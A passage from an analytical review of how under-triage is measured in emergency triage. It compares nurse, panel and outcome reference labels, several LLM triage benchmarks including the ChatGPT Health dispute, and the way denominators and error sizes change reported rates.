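The largest study of the first kind evaluates triage by nurses rather than by a model. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, looked at 5,315,176 adult visits to the same 21 Californian departments where they later measured delays. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses decided over several rounds which treatments indicate that a patient was critically ill. The study's definition of under-triage depends on the level the nurse assigned.

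| Level assigned at triage | The nurse under-triaged the patient if, later in the visit, there was |
|---|---|
| 2 | a lifesaving intervention within one hour of arrival |
| 3 | a lifesaving or critical intervention |
| 4 | any intervention on the list, more than one kind of resource, or a hospital admission |
| 5 | any intervention on the list, any resource at all, or a hospital admission |

Lifesaving interventions include putting the patient on a ventilator, giving a blood transfusion and moving the patient straight to intensive care or an operating room. Death in the department also counts. Critical interventions are the same events after the first hour, plus some urgent drugs and breathing support through a mask. Clinicians who checked 200 records without seeing the algorithm's classifications agreed with them in 96% of cases.

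By these definitions, the nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. When the sickest patients are looked at separately, missed emergencies appear to be a more serious problem than they do across all patients.

| Group of patients | What the nurses did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | under-triaged the patient | 3.3% |
| Patients with a lifesaving or critical intervention | assigned level 3, 4 or 5 | 34.1% |
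| Patients with a lifesaving intervention | assigned level 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 60.9% |
| Patients with a lifesaving intervention | assigned level 3, 4 or 5 | 14.1% |

All four figures describe the same nurses over the same five years. The 34.1% is 100% minus the 65.9% sensitivity that Sax and colleagues report, which people sometimes quote as the chance of recognizing a patient who needs lifesaving treatment. The nurses assigned level 1 to only 39.1% of patients who had a lifesaving intervention in the first hour. They assigned level 2 to most of the rest, so 85.9% were in one of the top two levels. Only about 28,400 patients, half a percent of the total, had such an early intervention, so they barely affect the rate for all visits.

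Outcome labels are attractive because they don't depend on anyone's reading of a handbook and a hospital can produce them for every visit. Sax and colleagues also used them to identify systematic errors by nurses. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients, and patients taking insulin or similar diabetes tablets had a 30% higher risk. Such errors don't cancel out in training data from thousands of nurses, because the nurses err in the same direction. A model that learned them would score well against nurse labels while under-triaging the same groups of patients.

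Triage assesses a patient's risk on arrival, while an outcome label records what happened later. A man with crushing chest pain belongs in level 2 even if his tests later show nothing wrong, but putting him in level 3 would count as correct under an outcome label. A patient who was stable on arrival and collapsed two hours later would count as under-triaged, even though no nurse could have foreseen it.

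Under-triage can also go undetected because it delays the treatment that determines the reference label. For example, a nurse might give a patient level 2 instead of level 1, and she might go onto a ventilator 70 minutes after arrival because nobody looked at her sooner. Because the treatment came after the first hour, it counts as critical rather than lifesaving, and level 2 is scored as correct. Sax and colleagues also excluded patients who left before a clinician saw them, some of whom may have waited so long because of their level.

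Simpler outcomes, such as the intensive care or death that Raita and colleagues' models predict, miss more patients who need urgent care. Ivanov and colleagues object that some patients who need care within minutes have neither outcome, since someone with a severe allergic reaction, very low blood sugar or an opioid overdose may recover quickly after the right drug and go home. The longer Californian list captures some of these patients. Concentrated sugar solution, which doctors give for very low blood sugar, accounted for more under-triaged level 3 patients than any other urgent drug (11,984 visits).

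Death alone is a poor guide to urgency. *Comment on van Wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a Dutch comparison of three triage systems by patient outcomes. In-hospital mortality in the least urgent category was 12.4% for the Netherlands Triage Standard, 6.3% for the Manchester system and 0.8% for the ESI, and the Dutch researchers suggested that the ESI carries less risk of under-triage. They may be right, but a patient who dies on a ward after ten days may have needed nothing urgent on the day of arrival, and hospitals that use different systems also receive different patients.

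The measured under-triage rate can differ several-fold depending on which of these labels is used. The share of all patients whom nurses under-triaged was 3.3% by outcomes in California, 10.3% by expert review in Moon and colleagues' Korean study and 19.8% by KATE's panel. It is always zero when the nurses' own labels are the reference. The hospitals also differ, so the label can't explain the whole spread, but someone comparing a vendor's 5% with a rival's 12% should first check that both used the same kind of label.

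The triage level assigned by a panel is probably the best main label for testing patient safety, because it is the only one that reflects what triage should have done with the information available. Outcomes are a good second label, particularly for finding patients whose urgency both the nurse and the panel underestimated. Nurse labels can show whether a model behaves like current staff, but not whether it is safer.

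### Cases on which doctors disagree

When KATE's reviewers disagreed about a case, they debated until they agreed or dropped the record. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept its panel's disagreements. The benchmark covers advice to the public rather than the queue in an emergency department, so its four levels describe where and when to seek care: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Its 914 cases come from five public collections of test scenarios, health conversations and patients' messages.

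Twenty emergency physicians rated the cases, with five rating each case. Each could choose one level or mark two neighbouring levels as defensible. If the five ratings differed too much on average, the case was put in an ambiguous group, which held 217 of the 914 cases. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score interpreted like kappa, was 0.86 for the annotated cases outside this group and 0.04 for those inside it.

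The five physicians rated only 667 of the 914 cases and were split on 217 of them, about a third. For the other 247, the researchers kept the label from the original collection, so those cases could not turn out ambiguous. Dividing 217 by 914 therefore understates the share of ambiguous cases.

More expertise doesn't obviously settle such cases. In another step of the study, a physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed ones and agreed with the panel's middle rating in six and with the level chosen by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in ten. An under-triage rate on cases like these would depend mostly on which doctor the tester had asked for the reference label.

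Linzmayer and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy and under-triage only on 527 clear cases, those with a single agreed level. That is defensible, but it makes the figures easier to misread. In practice the model will also see ambiguous cases, which were a third of the total here, and its under-triage rate on clear cases is a poor guide to how it handles them. A hospital that excludes ambiguous cases should report how many there were and what the model did with them, for example how often it chose a level less urgent than any that a panel member had accepted.

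### Choosing a level or answering in conversation

AcuityBench also puts each case to each model in two ways. In one, the model must choose a level. In the other, it replies as it would to a person asking for advice, and GPT-4.1 classifies the reply by the level it conveys. Linzmayer and colleagues ran twelve models five times per case and took the most common answer. Five of the models show the range of results.

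| Model | Accuracy, chosen level | Accuracy, conversation | Under-triage, chosen level | Under-triage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 71.9% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 76.7% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 77.2% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 78.0% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 61.9% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the twelve models when asked to choose a triage level, but only sixth in conversation, where it under-triaged more than three times as many cases. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 77.2% both ways, but its under-triage rate doubled in conversation, a change that accuracy alone would miss. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by seven points in conversation, while its under-triage more than tripled. For all twelve models, under-triage rose and over-triage fell in conversation, and these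 changes can offset each other in any score that counts both errors equally.

These models have since been superseded, but the reason for the shift will probably apply to newer ones too. In conversation, a model tends to recommend something mild first, such as ringing the doctor or visiting an urgent care clinic, and then list the signs that should send the person to an emergency department. This is good advice for someone with a cold, but it puts the most important sentence late for someone having a heart attack. When the two formats gave different levels, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time.

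Some of the gap may come from the judge, GPT-4.1. On 132 replies that two of the researchers also labelled, it agreed with them 75% to 84% of the time, while they agreed with each other 73% of the time. The judge is therefore about as good as a person at this task, but people aren't very good at it, because turning a paragraph of advice into a single level requires deciding which sentence matters.

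### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

That decision is central to an argument about ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Within days of the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 960 questions in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with measurements such as blood results and one with symptoms and history only. They submitted each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played the symptoms down, and obstacles such as a lack of insurance. The service had to answer with one of the four levels that AcuityBench later borrowed.

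The best-known result is that the model under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, described this as more than half of the cases that physicians thought needed emergency care. The figure is based on 33 of 64 responses, and the 64 cover just two illnesses.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
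|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (lack of insulin has made the blood acidic) | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

The researchers added the last row during peer review, after a referee asked about the small number of emergencies. Pooling all six illnesses gives 33 of 192, or 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues keep the groups separate because they see the contrast as the finding. In their view, the service recognizes textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. The asthma answers fit that reading. The patient had needed his inhaler four times in 12 hours, and his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing. ChatGPT Health noted that sign but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The pattern is plausible, but two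 illnesses are weak evidence for it.

The under-triage rate also depends on the reference labels. Three physicians, all of them authors, set the levels from clinical guidelines and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). For half of the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels. Twelve scenarios, including suspected appendicitis, a bleeding stomach and a possible minor stroke, allowed either "within 24 to 48 hours" or "emergency department now", and 99.5% of ChatGPT Health's responses to them fell within that range. Asthma had only one accepted answer, so advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours counted as a missed emergency. Had the physicians accepted both levels for asthma too, the ketoacidosis vignettes would have been the only emergencies left with a single accepted answer, and 5 of 32 were under-triaged. AcuityBench reused these labels without having its own physicians rate the cases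 again.

In the peer-review file for the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one referee also objected that real people don't write in headed sections with a list of lab values or demand a single letter in reply. The researchers had even instructed the service to choose a level when it would normally ask a question. They replied that a fixed format makes the answers comparable, admitted that they had tried no other wording, and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that tidy input is the best case, so 52% is probably a lower bound on failure in real use, but they didn't test this.

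The same referee remarked that the 960 runs amount to fewer than 960 independent tests. Race, sex and obstacles to care hardly changed the answers, so the 16 runs of each vignette are closer to repeats than to separate tests.

In March 2026, the critics David Fraile Navarro and colleagues replied with a paper whose title blamed the evaluation format rather than the models' capability. They tested five leading models on 17 scenarios they had written, presenting each once in the exam style and once as an ordinary patient's message. The models scored 6.4 points higher with the ordinary messages. Three models scored only 0% to 24% when they had to answer with a letter, although they recommended the emergency department in their own words. If this were the full explanation, the 52% would be an artefact of the lettered answer.

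Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then repeated the experiment on Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 vignettes, and the result reversed. The October revision of their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reports results for six models in four formats. The last column covers the four vignettes behind the original 52%.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
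|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Accuracy stays within six points across the formats, but emergency under-triage ranges from a sixth to a half. The models did better on the emergencies when they had to answer with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their earlier claim, that natural conversation improves triage, doesn't hold in general. Their October results, like AcuityBench's, now show that a model comes across as less urgent when it writes freely than when it picks a level.

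They still dispute whether those free-text answers are failures. All 48 judgments that rated a reply below the emergency level placed it only one level below. For the diabetic patient without lab results, a typical reply named ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once and be seen that day. It also said to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. The judging models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so "be seen today" became "24 to 48 hours". By a keyword count, 60% of all free-text replies made their advice conditional in this way. A physician who checked 23 sampled replies rated 20 as safe, and didn't accept that the asthma patient necessarily belonged in an emergency department.

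This is a good point, but it has limits, most of which Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. Only one physician did the checking, on a sample chosen to include difficult cases. The models gave new answers in each format, so a different score may reflect different advice as well as different scoring. The researchers tested models through programming interfaces, whereas ChatGPT Health is a product with its own settings. They also used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On that variant, ChatGPT Health was wrong on one of the four emergency vignettes, so the fair comparison for their 16.7% is 25%. That 25% comes from only four answers, one to each vignette, which is very little to compare with.

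Neither the original study nor the replication measured how often ChatGPT Health sends people with emergencies to the wrong place. The 52% figure comes from two illnesses, one prompt and one strict label, so it shouldn't be quoted as a rate for emergencies in general. The replication doesn't show that the product is safe either. The guidelines behind the labels class ketoacidosis as an emergency, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged it in 5 of 16 responses that included the blood results, while the other models got that vignette right every time in all four formats.

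### Matching the test to the use

Software that places patients in an emergency department queue has to produce a triage level, so Lee and colleagues' test, which asks for one, uses a realistic format. The conversational results matter for tools that write to patients and for triage assistants that give the nurse a paragraph to read. Testers of those tools have to score the text the reader will see, preferably with clinicians checking a sample, and decide in advance how to score conditional advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one in which the model can ask questions and receives scripted answers before anyone scores its advice. That experiment would suit a hospital too, because triage nurses routinely ask questions.

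Small changes in the instructions also change accuracy. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%. These were the highest accuracies in their study, though they came from a single run. A hospital that tests a model with one prompt and deploys it with another hasn't tested the system it will use. The exact prompt, the model version and the rule for turning replies into triage levels belong in the test report with the reference label, and a change to any of them is a reason to repeat the test.

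## Measuring under-triage level by level

Two teams can test the same model on the same patients, with the same reference label and prompt, and still publish different under-triage rates. Both count the patients whom the model placed too low, but they may divide that count by different groups of patients, and they may disagree about how many levels too low a placement must be to count as an error.

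### One count, three denominators

In the Korean children's test, the language model assigned 97 high-acuity children to level 4 or 5, and XGBoost assigned 143. Lee and colleagues report this severe under-triage as 0.65% and 0.96% of all 14,832 children. These percentages are low partly because almost nine in ten of the children had a reference label of 3, 4 or 5, so this error could not have happened to them.

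Researchers use "under-triage rate" for at least three different fractions:

- **The rate among all patients** divides the misses by everyone in the test.
- **The rate among urgent patients** divides the misses by the patients who truly belonged in the urgent group. It equals 100% minus the sensitivity for that group.
- **The rate in the low-urgency stream** divides the misses by the patients whom the model sent to that stream, rightly or wrongly.

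In the Korean test, the low-urgency stream is levels 4 and 5. XGBoost placed 5,251 of the 6,484 children who belonged there in that stream, along with 1,542 from levels 1 to 3, for a total of 6,793. The language model placed 5,197 children there.

| Severe under-triage as a share of | XGBoost | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 143 / 14,832 = 0.96% | 97 / 14,832 = 0.65% |
| High-acuity patients | 143 / 1,669 = 8.6% | 97 / 1,669 = 5.8% |
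| Patients sent to level 4 or 5 | 143 / 6,793 = 2.1% | 97 / 5,197 = 1.9% |

The rate among urgent patients is the chance that an arriving child who is critically ill ends up in the low-urgency stream. The rate in the low-urgency stream is the chance that a child already there is critically ill, which the nurse watching the waiting room needs to know. The rate among all patients is useful for planning. In a department that sees 100 children a day, a rate of 0.65% means about two such misses every three days.

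The rate among urgent patients is the best of the three for judging whether a model is safe for the sickest patients, because adding well patients to the test doesn't change it. The rate among all patients is the rate among urgent patients multiplied by their share of the test, here 5.8% × 11.25% = 0.65%. A model that sent every high-acuity child in this test to level 4 or 5 would have a severe under-triage rate of only 11.25% by the published definition.

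The rate of severe errors in the low-urgency stream can make a weaker model look almost as good as a stronger one. XGBoost made 47% more severe errors than the language model, but its rate is only 13% higher because it sent more children to the stream. It correctly kept more level 4 and 5 children there, but it also sent 1,399 level 3 children, compared with the language model's 1,031. Those level 3 children were under-triaged too, yet they lower the rate because they add to the denominator.

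### The dispute in trauma care

Trauma centres, the hospitals that specialize in severe injuries, have argued over the same choice of denominator. When an injured patient is on the way, the hospital can call out a full trauma team, a smaller one or none. Staff later grade the injuries on the Injury Severity Score, where a score above 15 conventionally counts as severe. The Cribari or "matrix" method divides the number of severely injured patients who did not get a full team by the number of all patients who did not get one, which makes it a rate in the low-urgency stream. Peng's method divides the same number by the number of all severely injured patients, so it is a rate among urgent patients.

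*Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports both for 2,076 admissions to a trauma centre in Ohio. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) reports both for five hospitals, before and after a change in the rules for calling the trauma team. A second Swedish study, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, also reports both, and *Undertriage of major trauma patients at a university hospital* gives the counts needed to calculate them.

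| Study | Severely injured, no full team | Cribari method | Peng's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunham and colleagues | 363 | 363 / 1,671 = 21.7% | 363 / 565 = 64.2% |
| Linder and colleagues, old rules | 50 | 50 / 1,037 = 4.8% | 50 / 93 = 53.8% |
| Linder and colleagues, new rules | 39 | 39 / 551 = 7.1% | 39 / 79 = 49.4% |
| *Trauma triage criteria* | 47 | 47 / 421 = 11.2% | 47 / 163 = 28.8% |
| *Undertriage of major trauma patients* | 10 | 10 / 30,075 = 0.03% | 10 / 95 = 10.5% |

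The two Swedish rows, for the old and new rules, show a flaw in the Cribari method. The new rules were meant to stop hospitals from calling a small team for people who were barely hurt. They cut those calls from 988 to 531, almost entirely among patients without severe injuries. The number of severely injured patients without a full team also fell, from 50 to 39, yet the Cribari rate rose from 4.8% to 7.1% because hundreds of lightly injured people had been removed from its denominator. The two under-triage rates moved in opposite directions, though neither changed by more than chance could explain. Linder and colleagues had foreseen this problem, calculated both rates, and call it an "inherent error" of the method.

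The 0.03% in the last row is the most extreme figure. One in ten severely injured patients went without a team, but the rate is this low because the hospital called no team for 30,075 patients, almost none of whom had severe injuries. For the same reason, *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* (2025), a study of injured children of whom only 0.07% died, uses Peng's method.

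Dunham and colleagues object to the numerator in Peng's method because the Injury Severity Score measures damage to the body, not whether a patient needed a trauma team on arrival. Among severely injured patients, 5.5% of those who went without a full team died in hospital, compared with 24.8% of those who got one. Counting only patients who died or had a long stay, or reviewing selected records by hand, gave much lower under-triage rates. For the same admissions, the rate ranged from 1.5% to 64.2%, depending on the numerator and denominator. Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) lists another variant, which divides by the number of patients who met the hospital's own criteria for calling the team. This has the advantage of judging staff by what they could have known on arrival.

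The meaning of the 5% ceiling on under-triage that Gaber and colleagues cite from trauma care also depends on how under-triage is calculated. Linder and colleagues apply the ceiling to the Cribari rate and say that no accepted limit exists for the rate among the severely injured. Dunham and colleagues apply the same 5% limit to the rate among the severely injured and find that none of seven earlier studies met it, with rates from 15.3% to 84.6%. A vendor's claim that a triage model's under-triage is "below the accepted 5%" therefore means very little unless the vendor also states how the rate was calculated. In the Korean test, the language model's severe under-triage is below 5% among all patients and in the low-urgency stream, but above 5% among high-acuity patients.

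### The size of the error

Papers also differ on which errors to count. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, tested models on 353 visits to an American children's hospital and report "significant undertriage" of 6.25% for their best one. By their formula, this is the number of level 2 children whom the model placed in level 3, 4 or 5, divided by the number of all patients. A caption in the same paper instead defines it as an error of at least two levels. The 6.25% can't be compared directly with the 0.65% that Lee and colleagues report, because the two figures measure different things.

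A third approach is the cumulative under-triage rate, which Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, use in a benchmark called EHR2Dial-Triage:

U(r) = share of patients for whom (assigned level − reference label) ≥ r

U(1) is the overall under-triage rate. U(2) counts only patients placed at least two levels too low, and U(3) only those placed at least three levels too low. In the invented three-level example of 100 patients, the model placed 11 too low, one of them by two levels, so U(1) is 11% and U(2) is 1%.

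| Error | Severe under-triage | Two levels or more | "Significant", Aljohani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to level 2 | no | no | not tested |
| Level 1 to level 3 | no | yes | not tested |
| Level 1 to level 4 or 5 | yes | yes | not tested |
| Level 2 to level 3 | no | no | yes |
| Level 2 to level 4 or 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Level 3 to level 4 | no | no | no |
| Level 3 to level 5 | no | yes | no |

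The severe under-triage rate does not count a level 1 patient assigned to level 3, who may be dying in a queue behind people with abdominal pain. The two-level rate counts that patient, but it also counts a level 3 patient assigned to level 5, which is usually a much smaller problem. Level 5 patients cannot be under-triaged, so a test set with many of them has a lower under-triage rate among all patients.

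EHR2Dial-Triage shows how much the choice affects a ranking. Zhu and colleagues built 4,041 conversations between a simulated triage nurse and a simulated patient from records of real emergency visits. In one experiment, eleven models each read the same 1,013 finished conversations and assigned an ESI level, with the level in the record as the reference label. The six models below cover the range of results, and their ranks are out of all eleven.

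| Model | Quadratic weighted kappa | Rank | Overall under-triage | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.517 | 1 | 41.3% | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.411 | 2 | 46.0% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.400 | 4 | 37.3% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.298 | 7 | 33.7% | 1 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.124 | 9 | 40.5% | 3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.052 | 11 | 62.1% | 11 |

The model with the best kappa ranked fourth on under-triage, and the model with the least under-triage ranked seventh on kappa. The order changes again when only larger errors count. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, both since superseded, under-triaged by more than one level less often than several of the freely downloadable models. Depending on the measure used, a buyer could justify at least three different choices from this test.

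The under-triage rates are high partly because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many urgent cases. About 48% of the 4,041 visits were level 1 or 2, compared with about one in seven at American emergency departments. Readers can use the rates to rank the models, but not to predict how often the models would under-triage ordinary arrivals.

The researchers also checked whether low stated confidence could identify a model's worst errors, and it mostly could not. Among models with enough cases of severe under-triage to compare, all but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were at least as confident in those answers as in their correct ones. A hospital that plans to have nurses review only the low-confidence answers should first run this comparison on its own model.

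### An average that hides level 1

Even when the denominator and the size of the error are defined, a single figure for all patients can hide a group for whom the model nearly always fails. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAFE-Triage, a framework for evaluating tools that advise patients directly, and as part of it compares two tools on 10,030 real emergency cases. One was GPT-5.2 with a prompt, and the other used a statistical model to set the triage level and a language model to write the text.

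The prompted tool under-triaged 13.1% of all patients but 67.1% of level 1 patients. The overall figure is an average of the rates at each level, weighted by the number of patients at that level, just as accuracy is a weighted average of the recalls. The last two columns apply the same rates to the mix of patients that Raita and colleagues found in American emergency departments.

| Reference label | Share of test | Under-triage rate | Points of the overall rate | Share in US departments | Points with that mix |
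|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11.8% | 67.1% | 7.9 | 1.9% | 1.3 |
| Level 2 | 48.6% | 10.4% | 5.1 | 12.5% | 1.3 |
| Level 3 | 39.2% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 48.7% | 0.1 |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 0.4% | 0% | 0 | 37.0% | 0 |
| All | | | 13.1 | | 2.7 |

If the rates at each level stayed the same, this tool's overall under-triage rate in an ordinary department would be 2.7%. That is below 5%, but the tool would still place two thirds of the most urgent patients too low. Level 1 has a large effect on the 13.1% only because the hospital admitted every patient in this test, which made the sickest patients unusually common.

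The two tools differ much more in the size of their errors than in the number. The tool with the statistical model under-triaged 29.8% of all patients, a little over twice as many as the prompted tool. But it placed 45.1% of level 1 patients two or more levels too low, more than twenty times the prompted tool's 1.9%. One likely reason is that the statistical model calculates a probability-weighted average of the possible levels and rounds it. A patient who might be level 1 or level 3 then comes out as level 2, and few patients come out at the highest or lowest level. Heerschap and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the tool's fixed yes-or-no questions captured too little about each patient.

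Neither tool received vital signs, which the nurses who set the reference labels had, so some of this under-triage probably reflects missing information. The comparison also unfairly favors the statistical model, because the researchers had fitted it to the same cases.

### Level 1 patients placed in level 2

Nearly all of the prompted tool's errors at level 1 were off by one level, and it isn't obvious how dangerous those errors are. In the Manchester system, placing a patient in the second category instead of the first raises the maximum wait by ten minutes, which is far too long for someone who has stopped breathing. Placing a patient in the third category instead of the second raises it by fifty minutes.

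However, level 1 patients seldom depend on a model's answer. Aljohani and colleagues left level 1 out of their test because most children at that level see a doctor at once, without a nurse deliberating over which level to assign. The level 1 patients who do depend on the model are more likely to be those who look less ill than they are.

Heerschap and colleagues describe two patients who may be of this kind. A man in his sixties had worsening back pain, weak legs and loss of bowel control. A woman in her twenties had a fever, a headache and a stiff neck. Both were recorded as level 1. The prompted tool identified a possible serious spinal cause in the man and possible meningitis in the woman, and it put both in level 2 in all 20 runs. As described, neither patient obviously needed an immediate lifesaving intervention, and both fit the ESI's description of level 2 as high-risk, so another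 nurse might well have chosen level 2 too. The other tool's answers look much more dangerous. It put both patients in level 3, labeled the man's problem low back pain, and asked the woman about neck stiffness in only 2 of 20 runs.

The nurses in Sax and colleagues' study also placed many of the most urgent patients in level 2. Of the patients who soon needed a lifesaving intervention, they put 39.1% in level 1 and 85.9% in the top two levels. Of the patients with a recorded level of 1, the prompted tool put 32.9% in level 1 and 98.1% in the top two. The definitions of an urgent patient differ, so this doesn't make the tool safer than the nurses, but it does suggest that exact recall at level 1 is a harsh test when used alone.

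Rating a level 1 patient as level 2 is probably tolerable in a department where level 2 patients see a clinician within minutes, and dangerous in one where they wait an hour on a busy night. A hospital can check these waiting times in its own records before deciding how much weight to give such errors. For a tool that people use at home, the intended setting for SAFE-Triage, both levels mean going to an emergency department, but a level 1 patient may need an ambulance rather than a lift from a relative.

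### Low under-triage without any triage

A model can achieve a low under-triage rate without telling patients apart. In the Korean test, assigning every child to level 3 gives lower rates than either real model on both under-triage measures that Lee and colleagues report for all patients.

| | "Level 3 for everyone" | XGBoost | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe under-triage, all patients | 0% | 0.96% | 0.65% |
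| Overall under-triage | 11.25% | 16.05% | 14.82% |
| Over-triage | 43.72% | 14.54% | 26.58% |
| Level 1 recall | 0% | 52.2% | 38.2% |

The rule cannot produce severe under-triage, because it never assigns level 4 or 5. Its overall under-triage rate equals the share of high-acuity children, because it places all of them too low. Assigning level 2 to everyone would reduce under-triage to 1.7%, with 88.7% over-triage.

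MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical language model, never assigned level 4 or 5 in EHR2Dial-Triage, so it had no severe under-triage. It still placed 40.5% of patients too low, and its kappa of 0.124 was among the worst. In the test by Aljohani and colleagues, MedLLaMA2-7B under-triaged only 1.71% of children when it read a short summary of each case, but it over-triaged 81.14%. The language model they had trained further on local records under-triaged 13.35% and over-triaged 12.50%. It under-triaged more children than MedLLaMA2-7B, but it is far more useful to a nurse because it over-triaged far fewer.

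Even the prompted tool in SAFE-Triage under-triaged 13.1% of the 10,030 patients, while assigning every patient level 2 would have under-triaged 11.8%. The tool is still better than that rule, because it recognized a third of the level 1 patients and over-triaged fewer people, but the overall under-triage rate doesn't show this.

Reporting over-triage beside under-triage exposes most of these cases. It also helps to score constant rules, which assign every patient the same level, on the same test set, with one rule for each level the model uses often. If the model does not beat the best of these rules on a measure, its score on that measure is not evidence of triage skill.

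### Fewer severe errors but more missed children

The two Korean models rank differently depending on which errors are counted. The language model had a lower rate of severe under-triage, but it identified only 96 of the 251 level 1 children, while XGBoost identified 131. Each model assigned four level 1 children to level 4 or 5. The other level 1 children they missed, 151 for the language model and 116 for XGBoost, went to level 2 or 3, errors that the severe under-triage rate does not count.

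All of the language model's advantage in severe under-triage is therefore at level 2, where it sent 93 of 1,418 children (6.6%) to level 4 or 5 and XGBoost sent 139 (9.8%). This comparison leaves out the level 2 children sent to level 3, but the published counts give a minimum for all level 2 under-triage by the language model. It under-triaged 2,198 children in total, of whom 1,031 were level 3 and 155 were level 1. The remaining 1,012 were either level 2 children or level 4 children sent to level 5. Since the model gave level 5 to only 48 children, 29 of them correctly, at most 19 of the 1,012 can have been level 4. So it placed at least 993 of the 1,418 level 2 children, or 70%, in level 3 or lower.

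XGBoost gave the right level to 882 of the same children, so it can have under-triaged at most 536, or 38%. The language model made 46 fewer severe errors at level 2, but it placed at least 457 more level 2 children below the line that separates patients in danger from the rest. Which model is safer depends on how much more harm a severe error does than a one-level error. The published headline of 0.65% against 0.96% makes it hard to see that the language model under-triaged about ten more level 2 children for each severe error it avoided at that level.

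The overall under-triage rates, 14.82% and 16.05%, don't show this difference. More than half of the children the language model under-triaged were high-acuity. For XGBoost the share was at most 28%, because most of the children it under-triaged were level 3 patients placed in level 4 or level 4 patients placed in level 5.

The language model probably makes few severe errors partly because it often chooses level 3, and predictions near the middle of the scale are rarely far from the correct level. Its training encouraged this because the reward had an extra penalty for assigning a level 1 or 2 child to level 4 or 5. Choosing level 3 avoids that penalty and is close to the correct level for most children.

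Lee and colleagues say the language model isn't uniformly safer. They compare its 38.2% recall at level 1 with the sensitivity of 70% to 80% or more that validation studies usually report for established triage systems in high-urgency children. The comparison is rough because those studies often group the top levels together, but the paper's conclusion that the model should not be used on its own to identify the sickest children seems right.

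They also read the records of the four level 1 patients whom the language model had assigned to level 4. Three were toddlers with stable recorded vital signs who came in with vomiting, poor appetite or a cut foot. The fourth was 18 and had a history of mood disorder. The nurse had written "DI", meaning drug ingestion, as part of the main complaint, and the model interpreted it as diarrhoea. Reviewing four records takes about an hour, and it revealed an error that no rate would have shown. A hospital can prevent this error by banning the abbreviation or expanding it before the note reaches the model.

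### The minimum table

A tester can avoid most of these problems by publishing one row for each reference label, as in the example below for the prompted tool in SAFE-Triage. The counts come from the percentages Heerschap and colleagues publish for each level, so some may be off by two or three patients. A dash marks an error that cannot happen at that level.

| Reference label | Patients | Right level (recall) | Too low by one level | Too low by two or more | Too high |
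|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1,185 | 390 (32.9%) | 772 (65.1%) | 23 (1.9%) | – |
| Level 2 | 4,872 | 4,034 (82.8%) | 507 (10.4%) | 0 (0.0%) | 331 (6.8%) |
| Level 3 | 3,930 | 1,340 (34.1%) | 8 (0.2%) | 0 (0.0%) | 2,578 (65.6%) |
| Level 4 | 39 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | – | 39 (100%) |
| Level 5 | 4 | 0 (0%) | – | – | 4 (100%) |

Each percentage is out of the patients in its own row, so it does not depend on the mix of triage levels in the test. Splitting under-triage by size separates level 1 patients sent to level 2 from those sent further down. The over-triage column helps reveal a rule that moves everyone up, and here it shows that the tool placed two thirds of level 3 patients too high.

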